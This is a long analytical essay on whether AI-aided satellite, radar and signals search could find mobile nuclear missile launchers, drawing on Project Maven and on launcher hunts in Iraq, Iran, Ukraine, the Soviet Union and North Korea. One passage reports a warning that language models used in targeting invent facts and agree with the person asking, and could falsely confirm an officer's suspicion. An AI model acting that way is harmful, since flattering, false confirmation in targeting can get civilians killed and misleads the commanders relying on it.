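An air-defence site up to 250 metres across can fill about 60,000 pixels at this resolution, while an 18-metre launcher fills about 45 and looks much like any other long truck. The site will also still be there after 13 hours of processing, but a launcher could have crossed the country by then. Faster computers have shortened that delay, but the image must still be recent. The software used by Marcum and colleagues found places where launchers sometimes stand. They could not even use launch vehicles as proof that a site was active, because crews routinely move them between sites or store them in nearby buildings.

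Searching for smaller targets also requires more windows. *Satellite Imagery Multiscale Rapid Detection with Windowed Networks* (2018) notes that this kind of search works for objects of a single size, hundreds of metres across. Shrinking the windows from 256 metres to 32, with the same overlap, would require 64 times as many, or about 1.3 billion for the Chinese study area. If the network made errors at the same rate per window, it would also raise 64 times as many false alarms. Newer detectors process a large image in one pass, which takes less computing, but a truck, a shed or a shadow can still cause an error in just as many places.

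One remedy is to use the surroundings as evidence. The Missouri group did this in a later paper, *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* (Cannaday, Davis and colleagues, 2020), by detecting the component objects of a site separately and combining the detections by location. The same idea could help with launchers, since a long truck with guard vehicles in front and a fuel tanker behind is better evidence than a long truck alone. A crew that travels without its convoy removes that evidence.

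### Vehicles in radar images

A continuous search depends on radar. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested radar recognition on MSTAR, an American military collection of images of ten vehicle types, and networks now score about 99% on it. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) investigated what those scores depend on by blanking out the vehicle in every image and training a network on the narrow frame of ground that remained. The network still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Researchers have known since about 2004 that the ground in MSTAR differs from one vehicle type to the next, so a network can learn to identify vehicles from the ground around them.

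A newer collection, *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), was meant to be more demanding. It covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of terrain, with images taken at different radar frequency bands and viewing angles to allow tests of how changes in sensor and geometry affect recognition. Shaya trained a network on images from two simple settings, sandstone and bare soil, and then tested it on images from factory, city and woodland settings. Separately, Shaya varied the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar points down at the ground.

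| Test on ATRNet-STAR (guessing scores 2.5%) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Familiar terrain | 96.8% |
| Unfamiliar terrain | 22.8% |
| Unfamiliar terrain, network shown only the vehicle | 30.8% |
| Viewing angle 15° from the nearest one in training | 57% |
| 30° away | 39% |
| 45° away | 26% |

On unfamiliar terrain, the background made the network less accurate. Removing it raised accuracy by eight points, but more than two-thirds of the network's answers were still wrong. Accuracy also dropped in other networks of the same general kind, which scored between 12.9% and 33.6% when the collection's creators tested them on the same terrain change. Pretraining on more radar images did not fix the problem either. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 of them, scored 16.8%, although Shaya tried only one way of adapting it.

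These figures weaken the common inference that a network accurate in the places where its engineers collected their data will be accurate elsewhere. A score of 97% in those places doesn't rule out failure in a valley that no one has imaged from that angle before. The figures can't be used to estimate how often an American system would recognise a North Korean launcher. Choosing among 40 vehicles, 13 of them cars, is in one respect harder than picking out a truck 18 metres long, and an intelligence agency may have many more images than Shaya used.

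### The false-alarm problem

North Korea covers about 120,000 square km. Suppose ten launchers are in the open, and a detector finds nine of them while raising one false alarm per 1,000 square km. It would produce nine correct alerts and 120 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alerts would be correct. The detector would still be excellent by ordinary standards, because it would raise a false alarm on only about one in every million patches of land 32 metres across.

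The Missouri software produced about 23 false candidates per 1,000 square km before human review, when searching for something far larger than a truck. At that rate, a search of all of North Korea would produce about 2,800 false candidates.

A second sensor can remove most of the false alarms if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose it checks all 129 alerts, which include 9 real launchers and 120 false alarms, and confirms 90% of the launchers and 5% of the false alarms. About eight launchers and six false alarms remain, so 57% of the remaining alerts are real. Confirmation by the second sensor multiplies the odds that an alert is real, initially 9 to 120, by 0.90/0.05, or 18. The table shows this case and several variations.

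| Search | Launchers found, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 9 | 120 | 7% |
| Second sensor must agree | 8.1 | 6 | 57% |
| Third sensor must also agree | 7.3 | 0.3 | 96% |
| Alert from either of two sensors is enough | 9.9 | 240 | 4% |
| Second sensor must agree, but 30 lookalikes fool it | 8.1 | 31.5 | 20% |
| One sensor, launchers known to be in a tenth of the country | 9 | 12 | 43% |

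Requiring another sensor to confirm each alert removes false alarms but also discards some real launchers. If three sensors must agree, nearly every alert is real, but the attacker misses almost three launchers in ten. If the attacker accepts an alert from either of two sensors, it misses almost none but has to deal with 240 false alarms. A disarming strike needs both few missed launchers and few false alarms, which only better sensors or more looks can provide.

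The calculation for 30 lookalikes assumes that a quarter of the first sensor's false alarms are long fuel tankers, which the second sensor mistakes for launchers nine times in ten. Two sensors that both respond to size and shape are likely to share such errors. A radar and a radio receiver are less likely to share them, because a tanker doesn't transmit like a missile unit. Decoys would make shared errors more common.

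An attacker with plenty of weapons might simply strike all 129 places. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war they began against Iran in February 2026. At that rate, an attacker could handle 129 alerts but not 2,800. But it would bomb 120 places with no launcher, presumably hitting many civilian trucks, and still miss the tenth launcher. If it used nuclear weapons, the strikes on false alarms alone would devastate the country.

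### Confidence scores and scarce examples

People can easily mistake a network's confidence score for the probability that a detection is correct. In the Missouri experiment, all 9,278 detections scored at least 99%, but only 15 of the 2,079 candidate locations (0.7%) were missile sites.

The mix of training images explains most of this gap. The training set had four pictures of empty land for each picture of a site, so a score of 99% could be accurate only where about one window in five contains a site. Moving from those starting odds of 1 to 4 up to 99 to 1 takes evidence that favours a site by a factor of 396. The study area had 16 sites in enough land for 1.35 million side-by-side windows, so the starting odds there were about 1 to 84,500. Multiplying those by 396 gives odds of about 1 to 213, the same order of magnitude as the actual rate of one in 139. Engineers can correct for this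 if they know how rare the target is, but an attacker would have to guess how many launchers are out of their tunnels that day.

Networks can also misidentify vehicles seen from angles missing from their training images. Shaya trained a network on 30 vehicle types at two viewing angles and another ten types at only one of them, then tested it at the angle those ten lacked. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, it recognised 9% of the images of those ten types, compared with 22.4% when none of the 40 types had training images at the test angle. It labelled 89.5% of the images as one of the 30 familiar vehicles, apparently because it had learned to treat the angle as a clue to the vehicle type. A network could therefore confidently identify a launcher as an ordinary truck if satellites had previously photographed the launcher from only one side. Shaya suggests that operators, who always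 know the viewing angle, send an image to an analyst whenever the library has nothing close to it.

Training images of new launchers are scarce. Even an intelligence agency with hundreds of pictures of a missile on parade may have none of it under wet branches. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) reports 63.5% accuracy in telling apart six classes of aircraft in radar images with ten training images per class. That is far better than guessing, but a strike requires much higher accuracy. The Missouri group made up for its own shortage by rotating pictures taken from overhead, but this works less well for radar, where shadows and reflections depend on the direction of view. Engineers can generate artificial radar images from computer models of a vehicle, though Shaya cautions that these still differ from real ones.

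### Change, movement and the next look

Other software can reduce false alarms by narrowing the search or adding independent evidence. Change detection compares two images of the same place and flags the differences. A shed that the detector mistakes for a launcher will appear in both images, so the comparison filters it out. Ordinary traffic also changes between images, so this method is more useful at a remote tunnel entrance than on a highway.

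Software can also learn the normal pattern of movement around a base and flag unusual activity, such as guards and fuel trucks leaving together at night. Even a rough forecast of where missiles will go could be valuable. In the last row of the table, confining the search to a tenth of the country raises the share of alerts that are real from 7% to 43%. But if an army breaks its peacetime routine in a war, the forecast could direct the search to the wrong area.

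Sensor fusion combines data from different sensors into one estimate of what is where. The hard part is deciding which detections belong to the same vehicle. If a radar locates a truck at 10:00 and a camera photographs the area at 10:05, the truck may have driven more than 3 km, and several other trucks may be within that distance. A wrong match makes two weak pieces of evidence look like one strong one, and analysts can lose track custody without noticing.

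Software can then use the combined estimate to calculate which observation would most reduce the uncertainty, and reassign a satellite or drone within seconds. The order of observations matters a great deal when there are 129 alerts and a camera can reach only 40 of them before the trucks move on. Machine speed helps the attacker because every delay widens the area to search.

Language models, which process text and increasingly images, are now part of these systems. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude in the Iran campaign through the Pentagon's Maven Smart System. Manson told Bateman that such models were not finding targets in imagery there but were speeding up the steps that lead to a decision. In a launcher hunt, an agent built on a language model could read years of intercepted messages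 and construction reports, more than any single analyst could, then list the tunnels and bridges that a heavy launcher could use and request new pictures of them. But Manson also warned that these models invent facts and tend to agree with the person asking. A model could therefore wrongly confirm an officer's suspicion that a convoy belongs to a missile unit.

### The secret missile search and Maven

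In June 2018, the Reuters report *Deep in the Pentagon, a secret AI program* (Stewart 2018) said that the Pentagon was increasing spending on secret research into AI that could help anticipate the launch of a nuclear-capable missile and track and target mobile launchers. A pilot project focused on North Korea, and officials might extend the work to Iran, Russia and China. Stewart told the radio programme Texas Standard that the work had moved from a concept to an "early prototype" with some successes, and compared its forecasts of where missiles would go to long-range weather forecasts. He said commanders did not yet trust it enough to use it in the war room. Because the programmes were classified, the report establishes that the United States was attempting this but not how well it worked.

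Far more is public about Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in April 2017 to find objects in drone video. When the Pentagon first tried the software in the field, in Somalia, detections flickered on and off because the algorithm judged each frame separately. The software also flagged so much that the analysts stopped using it, Manson recounts in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). After more tuning, it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no one had seen. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an accuracy of about 80% in identifying people, vehicles and building types a week after combat trials began.

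Early in Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms performed badly again because they had not been trained for Ukraine, snow or tanks. As Manson told Bateman, American staff gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, and the algorithms then began to find things. This is encouraging for an attacker with time to adapt, but an attacker attempting a disarming strike would need the algorithms to work before it fired the first shot.

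The most specific public figures come from Bloomberg, as relayed by Nordot. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow. These figures date from 2024, and today's models may well do better. They also measure a single judgement. At 60% per look, three independent looks would correctly identify the tank at least once about 94% of the time. In snow, at 30% per look, the result would be 66%, which is optimistic because the same snow affects all three looks, so they aren't independent. Manson reports that attempts to run target recognition aboard drones, rather than on large computers, have so far been unsuccessful.

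Maven has grown from a video tool into the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. The system takes in about 179 data streams, including intercepted signals. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that its users have doubled since January 2026 to more than 100,000. The Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling above $1 billion in 2025, and in March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a permanent programme. The Pentagon's chief AI officer credited it with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran.

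That total includes both targets that planners had chosen before the war and ones found during it, and it doesn't show how many the system had identified correctly. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using it may have been unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, said that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

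Outside evidence on accuracy is less favourable. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate, and a companion analysis of Somalia, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), found no evidence that early military AI had reduced harm. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers going home, but the US military rejected his claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but that did not establish who was in it. Similarly, detecting a large truck in a launcher hunt does not establish that it carries a nuclear missile.

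The system is hard to check independently. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a Georgetown University study of how the Army helped develop it, leaves out operational details as inappropriate to publish. Manson told NPR (2026) that she had heard assurances that users can rein in the system's errors, but she said this claim "needs to be continually tested".

### Testing for a strike that no one has attempted

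Even with full access, the Pentagon would struggle to test a system for a disarming strike. If finding, recognising, following and hitting a launcher must each succeed about 98.7% of the time, it would take about 229 consecutive successful trials to show with 95% confidence that just one of these steps is that reliable. The trials would also have to resemble a real strike, but an army's exercises use its own trucks, in its own woods, with crews who know they will not be bombed.

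Watching the opponent's real launchers in peacetime is more realistic, but the attacker has no complete list to check its results against. Marcum and colleagues could score their system only because people had searched the whole area by eye, which also revealed two sites missing from the public list they had started with. An attacker can confirm some of the launchers it finds but has no comparable way to identify the ones it missed.

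Statistics can partly get round this. Suppose a radar search finds eight launchers, an independent signals search finds six, and four appear in both. The radar found four of the six launchers that the signals search found, so its eight are probably about two-thirds of the total. The total would then be about 12, of which the two searches have found ten. This estimate holds only if a launcher that escapes one search is no more likely than the others to escape the second. But both searches would miss a launcher sitting silently in a tunnel the attacker doesn't know about. If there were five such launchers, the searches would produce the same figures, and the attacker would still conclude that it was missing only two.

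## What happened when armed forces hunted mobile launchers?

No country has gone to war to destroy another's mobile nuclear missiles, but air forces have hunted launchers that carry conventional ones. Two of the largest hunts took place in Iraq in 1991 and in Iran in 2026. Both times the attackers had far stronger air forces and weeks to search, but the defenders still had working launchers at the end. American intelligence also tried to track Soviet mobile missiles in the last years of the Cold War, and some scholars think it did much better than the public believed.

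### The Scud hunt of 1991

Iraq began firing missiles at Israel on 18 January 1991, soon after an American-led coalition started bombing to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. The missiles were Scuds, a Soviet design that Iraqi engineers had modified to fly about 650 km. Rosenau's study for the research organisation RAND, *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* (2001), notes that they were too inaccurate to have much military use. But if Israel retaliated, the coalition's Arab members might leave.

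Planners had hoped to remove most of the threat on the war's first night by bombing Iraq's fixed launchers, which intelligence analysts estimated at 28. Iraq never fired from them. Much, perhaps most, of its mobile force had left its bases by the end of August 1990, almost five months before the bombing. American analysts had noticed vehicles disappearing from the bases a few at a time but couldn't find out where they had gone.

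Over the 43-day war, coalition aircraft made about 1,460 strikes on missile targets. Nearly half hit fixed launch sites or places where a launcher might hide, such as culverts and highway overpasses, and about 30% hit factories and other infrastructure. Pilots reported attacking a mobile launcher in only about 215 of the strikes. Roughly 1,000 more patrols searched for launchers, found none and bombed something else. Counts that include such flights are higher, such as the 2,493 sorties in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*.

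Aircrews claimed to have destroyed about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed up to 20 more, although American intelligence had estimated that Iraq owned only 36. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, the US Air Force's official review, could not confirm that coalition aircraft had destroyed even one (quoted on FRONTLINE's *weapons* page). Most of what the aircraft hit seems to have been decoys, tanker trucks and other objects that looked like launchers to a sensor. On 30 January, American commanders showed reporters a video of a strike on what they said were at least three launchers, and possibly seven, but the vehicles were probably commercial fuel trucks.

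Rosenau cites two tallies of the surviving mobile launchers that UN inspectors accounted for after the war, one of 19 and the other of ten. Subtracting either from 36 does not show how many were destroyed, because the 36 was itself a guess. The Survey acknowledged that a few launchers may have been destroyed.

### Why seeing a launch seldom led to a kill

More than 80% of Scud launches took place at night, when the flash lit up the desert. Pilots on patrol saw 42 launches, but they could find the launcher well enough to drop a weapon in only eight cases (19%). The F-15E's sensors could examine a small patch of ground but not search a large one, so knowing which square mile a launcher was in was usually not enough for the crew to find it. The Air Force had already seen this problem in a trial in late 1990. Crews of several types of strike aircraft had the exact coordinates of a real Scud launcher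 but could barely find it at night, especially when the missile was lowered.

Launchers also drove away after firing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* gives the example of one that travels 8 km in ten minutes, which leaves pilots with about 200 square km to search. Launchers were no easier to find before they fired. Rosenau reports that Soviet crews took as long as 90 minutes to set up and launch, but the Iraqis had cut this to under half an hour. Iraqi crews also received their orders by landline or courier, so there was little radio traffic to intercept.

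British special forces began a ground search of western Iraq on 20 January, and American teams joined them on 7 February. The region covered about 75,000 square km. When a British team found a target, its report went to a control centre in Riyadh, then to a radar aircraft, then to a strike aircraft. Bombs arrived 50 minutes or more after the sighting, by which time a launcher moving at 40 km/h could be 33 km away. Some teams gave up waiting and fired their own anti-tank missiles. Rosenau judges that the search failed militarily but helped persuade Israel to stay out of the war, which was the main reason for sending the teams.

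Iraq fired less often after the first week. It launched 33 missiles in that week and 55 in the remaining 36 days, a fall from 4.7 a day to 1.5. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Mobile Short-Range Ballistic Missile Targeting in Operation DESERT STORM* (1991), a heavily censored study, suggests that the hunt contributed to the fall but calls the figures inconclusive, since Iraq may have had other reasons to save missiles. Rosenau is more sceptical about the ground teams. They worked only in the west, where Iraq fired at Israel, yet after the first week Iraq fired at Israel about as often as at the Arab states. That comparison doesn't test the air patrols, which covered both areas. The launch rate also rose again late in the war, and Iraq fired about as many missiles in the last eight days as in the second week.

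Calculations based on the missile's range and the terrain had correctly predicted the general launch areas, and within a week Iraqi crews were using only a few of them. But each area was still too big for aircraft to search. The agency's main lesson was that intelligence had to keep narrowing the area until a pilot could cover what was left. Machine analysis of images and signals may now be able to do this.

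### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel fought its first campaign against Iranian launchers in the twelve-day war of June 2025. Its aircraft won control of the air over western Iran within days. Israeli agents helped by attacking air defences and launchers with drones smuggled into the country. Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles, in salvos that shrank as the war went on. Israel said it had put roughly half of Iran's launchers out of action.

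The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and bombed it for nearly 40 days, until a ceasefire on 8 April. When the attack began, the usual estimate of Iran's force was 470 launchers. Either Iran had replaced its 2025 losses within eight months, or a 2025 count was wrong.

Estimates of the damage in 2026 differ widely. On 11 March, Israel's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, said that Iran had lost about two-thirds of its launchers (Vilches Arguello, 2026, *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses*). Another Israeli estimate that month was that about 60% of the 470 launchers had been destroyed or disabled (QOSHE, *US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran's missile launchers still intact*). In early April, American intelligence agencies estimated that about half were intact, including launchers that bombing had buried but not destroyed (Kogan,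 2026, *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact*). Israeli officials put the share still operational at only 20% to 25%, but the two governments apparently used different criteria (Soufan Center, 2026).

Those two April figures may both be right. If half of the launchers were intact but at most a quarter could fire, 120 to 140 were undamaged but unusable. Many of these were probably behind blocked tunnel entrances.

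Later estimates diverged further. In May, a senator asked Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, about a reported CIA assessment that Iran had kept more than three-quarters of its mobile launchers, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. *Evaluating the Damage to Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026), from FDD, a Washington institute that favours further strikes, reports that Cooper called such reports inaccurate but gave no figure. FDD estimated that Iran had lost about half the launchers, but acknowledged that no one knew how many of those were destroyed and how many were merely inaccessible.

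| Estimate | Launchers left, if Iran began with 470 |
|---|---|
| Zamir, 11 March: two-thirds lost | about 157 |
| Israeli military, March: 60% destroyed or disabled | 188 |
| Israeli officials, early April: 20–25% operational | 94–118 |
| American intelligence, early April: half intact, some of them buried | 235 |
| Reported CIA assessment, May: more than three-quarters kept | over 350 |
| FDD, late May: about half lost | 235 |

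Some of the spread may reflect real change, since crews had time to clear tunnels and make repairs once the ceasefire began. Three days into the ceasefire, American officials were already worried that Iran would bring launchers back out of underground storage, according to Israel Hayom's *Iran still has thousands of missiles, can restore launchers* (2026). Heller (2026) reported for Israel's Channel 13 that the missile force had been dug out and was working again by June. i24NEWS also mentions launchers in underground "missile cities" that the campaign had not struck. Blocking a tunnel therefore kept launchers out of use for weeks or months, which is useful in a conventional war if the attackers can keep coming back to block it again.

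Iran's rate of fire fell much faster than its launcher numbers. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said on 19 March that missile attacks on American forces were down 90%. If half of the launchers could still fire, the average one was firing at about a fifth of its earlier rate. Blocked tunnels and rationing probably each explain part of this drop. FDD says that Iran was saving missiles and relying more on drones. Even so, The Jerusalem Post reports that Iran fired 15 ballistic missiles at the United Arab Emirates on one day of the campaign.

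Iran could still fire large salvos after the ceasefire. Kuwait said it intercepted 30 ballistic missiles in one attack in early June (AFP, *Trump says Iran has '22 percent' of missiles left*, 2026). In November, American officials estimated that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, about half its pre-war stock, and was building more (i24NEWS, *Iran still holds half of pre-war missile arsenal*, 2026). They also admitted that the exact number was hard to track (The Jerusalem Post, *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*).

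American forces used Maven and the language model Claude in the campaign, but none of these estimates separates the launchers that software helped to find from the rest. AI may well have sped up the strikes, but the two allies' estimates of how many launchers were left in early April still differed by a factor of two.

### Launchers under drones in Ukraine

Mobile launchers have lasted surprisingly long in Ukraine, even though drones watch the front more closely than anyone watched Iraq in 1991. The United States began supplying HIMARS, a truck that fires guided rockets about 80 km, in June 2022. Russia soon claimed to have destroyed many, but the first loss confirmed by video came in March 2024. A Russian drone found the launcher near the front in the Donetsk region, and a ballistic missile hit it before it moved away.

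Before the 2024 strike, launcher crews had survived mainly by firing from well behind the front, driving off within minutes and hiding between missions. Surveillance is sparser farther from the front, and neither side can safely fly aircraft over the other's rear. The same conditions have protected Russia's truck-mounted Iskander missiles, which have hit Ukrainian cities throughout the war. But the 2024 strike shows that a drone can keep a launcher in view long enough for a fast missile to arrive, which coalition aircraft almost never managed in Iraq.

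### Tracking Soviet submarines and missiles

Long and Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that the Scud hunt has misled a generation of analysts, and they count Li among those who overestimate how hard it is to find mobile missiles. They use declassified histories, memoirs and interviews to show that American intelligence repeatedly did things that outside experts had called impossible. In the 1950s, for example, the Air Force was locating Soviet air bases, partly by questioning more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union, while many analysts at RAND thought that the United States could not find the bases.

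Their best evidence concerns submarines. Seabed microphones could detect Soviet submarines hundreds of kilometres away and locate them roughly, so that an American submarine could find one and follow it, sometimes for its whole patrol. In March 1978, satellites and Norwegian intelligence indicated that a Soviet missile submarine was about to leave port. The microphones picked it up, and the USS Batfish, towing a sonar array 335 metres long, was waiting for it in the Norwegian Sea.

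From the 1970s, the Soviet navy adapted by arming its new submarines with missiles that had enough range to be fired from waters near home, which were too shallow for the microphones to work at long distances. The US Navy responded with better towed sonar and temporary listening networks. David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said he had felt "very comfortable" about being able to do serious damage to the Soviet missile submarines at short notice.

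The evidence on land missiles is thinner. In July 1985, the year the Soviet Union deployed its road-mobile SS-25, President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to target such weapons. Signals intelligence was central to it. Satellites could locate a transmitter only to within several kilometres, but the content of its messages could reveal its position far more precisely. If a crew regularly reported reaching "Location XYZ" and analysts worked out over months which clearing that was, the next such report would give the launcher's position.

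Long and Green cannot show how often this worked. A history by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has two pages on the subject, but censors have blacked out both. A Russian officer wrote that intercepted signals had revealed the positions of the SS-24, a missile carried by train, but he was citing the Western press. Matthew Aid, a historian of the NSA, also credits it with intercepting communications from the SS-24 and the shorter-range SS-20. Long and Green infer that the same methods probably worked on the SS-25. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises their research but expects critics to object to how often they write "likely" or "could have".

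The rest of the system was also incomplete when the Cold War ended. The Pentagon had designed a stealthy high-altitude drone to watch the launchers continuously, but cancelled it before it entered service. A 1988 study found that new procedures could cut the time needed to retarget ten land-based missiles to just under 12 minutes, but the Air Force did not introduce them until the 1990s. According to the NSA history, the programme's standard was the ability to destroy at least 50% to 75% of the Soviet mobile force. Meeting it would have been valuable for limiting damage, but would have left between a quarter and half of the missiles available for retaliation. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have succeeded.

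Their objections to the Scud comparison are stronger. The United States had barely studied Iraq's launchers before the war, but it watched Soviet ones for years. A nuclear force can't easily rely on couriers and landlines, because its leaders need to reach it quickly. An attacker with nuclear missiles can succeed with a much less precise location than a pilot with a guided bomb needs. The SS-25 and its launcher weighed more than 100 tonnes, over twice as much as a Scud launcher, and could use fewer roads. This last point matters less for the many North Korean and Pakistani missiles that are closer to a Scud in size.

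### Slowing the fire and stopping it

The cases differ in ways that make any single verdict on mobile launchers unreliable.

| | Iraq, 1991 | Iran, 2026 | Ukraine, since 2022 | Soviet Union, 1980s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Open desert, with culverts and overpasses | Mountains and tunnel bases | Farmland and tree lines | Forests and long road networks |
| Air defence | Suppressed, though pilots usually stayed above 4,500 m | Too weak to prevent strikes on 13,000 targets | Strong on both sides | Strong enough to raise doubts about stealth bombers |
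| Time available | 43 days | Nearly 40 days | Years | Years of peacetime tracking |
| Survivors the attacker could accept | Many | Many | Many | A quarter to half of the force, by the American standard |
| Result | No confirmed kills from the air | Perhaps half lost, many of them only trapped | Few confirmed losses in the first two years | Some tracking success, never tested in war |

Attacks did far more damage to Iran's launcher force than to Iraq's, and Iran's use of tunnels may be one reason. Iraq had scattered its launchers months in advance, whereas Iran kept many of its own in tunnel bases whose entrances its enemies could find and bomb. Better sensors and weapons must also have helped, but the public evidence doesn't show how much.

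In each of these wars, the attacker could tolerate some launchers surviving, because the missiles had conventional warheads and defences could shoot many of them down. The deadliest Scud strike of 1991 killed 28 people in an American barracks in Saudi Arabia. Rosenau's other case shows that a defender who needs only a few survivors has a large advantage. During the Vietnam War, the United States flew up to 450 sorties a day to bomb the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route through Laos. By one estimate, North Vietnam could supply its forces in the south with 15 trucks a day, and at least that many were almost certain to get through.

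In a conventional war, a hunt for mobile launchers can also succeed without destroying any. If crews hide for three days after each launch instead of one, the rate of fire falls by two-thirds even though no launchers are lost. Something like this may have happened in Iraq. The delay matters little to a nuclear force, because a crew that hides for three days and fires on the fourth has still retaliated.

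An attacker would need months to eliminate nearly all the launchers, and the survivors could fire throughout that time. If bombing destroyed or trapped half of Iran's 470 launchers in 40 days, and half of the remainder every 40 days after that, it would take almost a year to reduce the force to one launcher. At the much faster pace that Israel claimed in March, it would take more than two months. Both estimates are optimistic for the attacker, because the last launchers are likely to have the best hiding places and the most careful crews.

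Some of the most useful information in a conventional hunt also comes too late for a disarming strike. In Iraq, pilots knew where to look mainly because a missile had just taken off. An attacker trying to prevent any nuclear launch has to find the launchers before they fire, as the Americans tried to do with the SS-25. It would have surprise on its side, and perhaps years of preparation and nuclear weapons, none of which the coalition used against Iraq's launchers. But it would get only one opening strike, and the result would be hard to judge, as it was in Iran.

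## Could North Korea's missiles be found and destroyed?

Launchers are easier to hunt in North Korea than they were in the Soviet Union. The country is small, has few good roads and weak air defences, and borders an American ally. In the best-known public calculation, published in 2017, satellites and drones could cover 97% of its roads. The threat this poses to the missiles depends on which ones the attacker has to destroy and whether they have already left their bases.

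### Which missiles reach which country

Only the ICBMs, of which 38 North counts at least ten, can reach the American mainland. The intermediate-range missiles can reach the American bases on Guam, and the Nodong can hit most of Japan. Nearly all the missiles can reach South Korea, including the shorter-range ones, which have 200 or more launchers. The number of launchers may be growing. In August 2024 state media showed 250 new ones for a missile that flies about 100 km, though this doesn't prove that North Korea has missiles for them.

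| Country in range | Launchers, on public estimates | Average survivors at 90% success per launcher | Success per launcher needed for a 90% chance of destroying all |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (mainland) | about 10 | 1 | 99.0% |
| Japan | 100, counting only the Nodong | 10 | 99.9% |
| South Korea | 200 | 20 | 99.95% |

Most of the surviving launchers would carry conventional warheads. If North Korea spread 40 nuclear warheads evenly over 200 launchers, about four of the 20 surviving launchers would carry nuclear warheads. Even so, an American president who worried only about ICBMs would have a far easier task than a South Korean president, whose capital is about 50 km from the border.

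North Korea has few ICBM launchers partly because it has struggled to get trucks big enough. In April 2012 it paraded what seemed to be six road-mobile ICBMs, and Chinese bloggers soon recognised the vehicles as Chinese-made. China at first denied exporting anything that UN sanctions banned (Lewis, Hanham and Lee, *That Ain't My Truck*, 2014). North Korea has since built its own heavy launchers and paraded about 15 in February 2023, but it could hardly replace any it lost during a war.

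### Valleys, tunnels and trains

Most of North Korea's missile bases are small and plain. CSIS's study of the Sakkanmol base describes a typical one as a few buildings in a narrow, dead-end mountain valley, with hardly any paved road and a simple checkpoint at the entrance. The launchers, missiles and support vehicles are in tunnels. By 2018, CSIS had located 13 of an estimated 20 undeclared bases.

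The walls of a dead-end valley block radar that looks in at a low angle, but a searcher who knows about the base has only one road to watch. Tunnels are also hard to dig in secret. The National Interest's *North Korea’s Tunnel Network Is Impressive (But Not Invulnerable)* lists signs that satellites can detect, such as heaps of excavated rock, power lines and roads strong enough for a launcher. CSIS traced how builders at Sangnam-ni cut roads into an empty valley, then added a hardened drive-through shelter and what is probably a tunnel complex 2.6 km further up.

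An attacker can know where a tunnel is without knowing what is inside. The base at Yongjo-ri has six tunnels for missiles, each with five or six compartments, according to The Korea Daily's *North Korea Expands Underground Missile Sites Placed Close to China*. The estimate that it holds 30 to 36 Nodongs comes from multiplying the number of tunnels by the number of compartments in each, so it is an estimate of storage space. Yongjo-ri and Sinpung-dong, the probable ICBM base, are each about 27 km from the Chinese border. An attacker would have to consider how China would react to explosions that close, especially nuclear ones.

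North Korea has also tried to make its missiles less dependent on roads. It fired short-range missiles from a railway carriage in September 2021 and one from under a reservoir a year later. RANE's *North Korea Cultivates Ultimate Deterrence* (2017) notes that the solid-fuelled Pukguksong-2 has a tracked launcher, which can leave the road more easily than a wheeled one. The Arms Control Association's *Missiles, Preemption, and the Risk of Nuclear War on the Korean Peninsula* lists silos and a nuclear torpedo among the projects under way in early 2024, and describes this dispersal as a response to South Korean plans to strike first. It adds that North Korea probably lacks enough fissile material to arm all these systems.

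### The case for a new era of counterforce

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that computers have undermined both hardening and hiding as ways to protect nuclear arsenals. A warhead from an American land-based missile had about a 54% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has more than a 74% chance now. For submarine-launched missiles, the article puts the current chance at 80% with the larger of two warheads, while Lieber and Press's policy brief puts it at 90%.

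Accuracy also makes it easier to fire several warheads at one target. Warheads must arrive at least three to five seconds apart, or the first explosion may destroy the second warhead. But six to eight seconds after an explosion near the ground, a dust cloud forms that can wreck incoming warheads for about 20 minutes. This used to limit an attacker to about two useful shots per target. Dust was a problem mainly when a warhead exploded nearby without destroying the target. Modern warheads nearly always either hit, so the attacker needs no second shot, or fail without exploding, so they create no dust.

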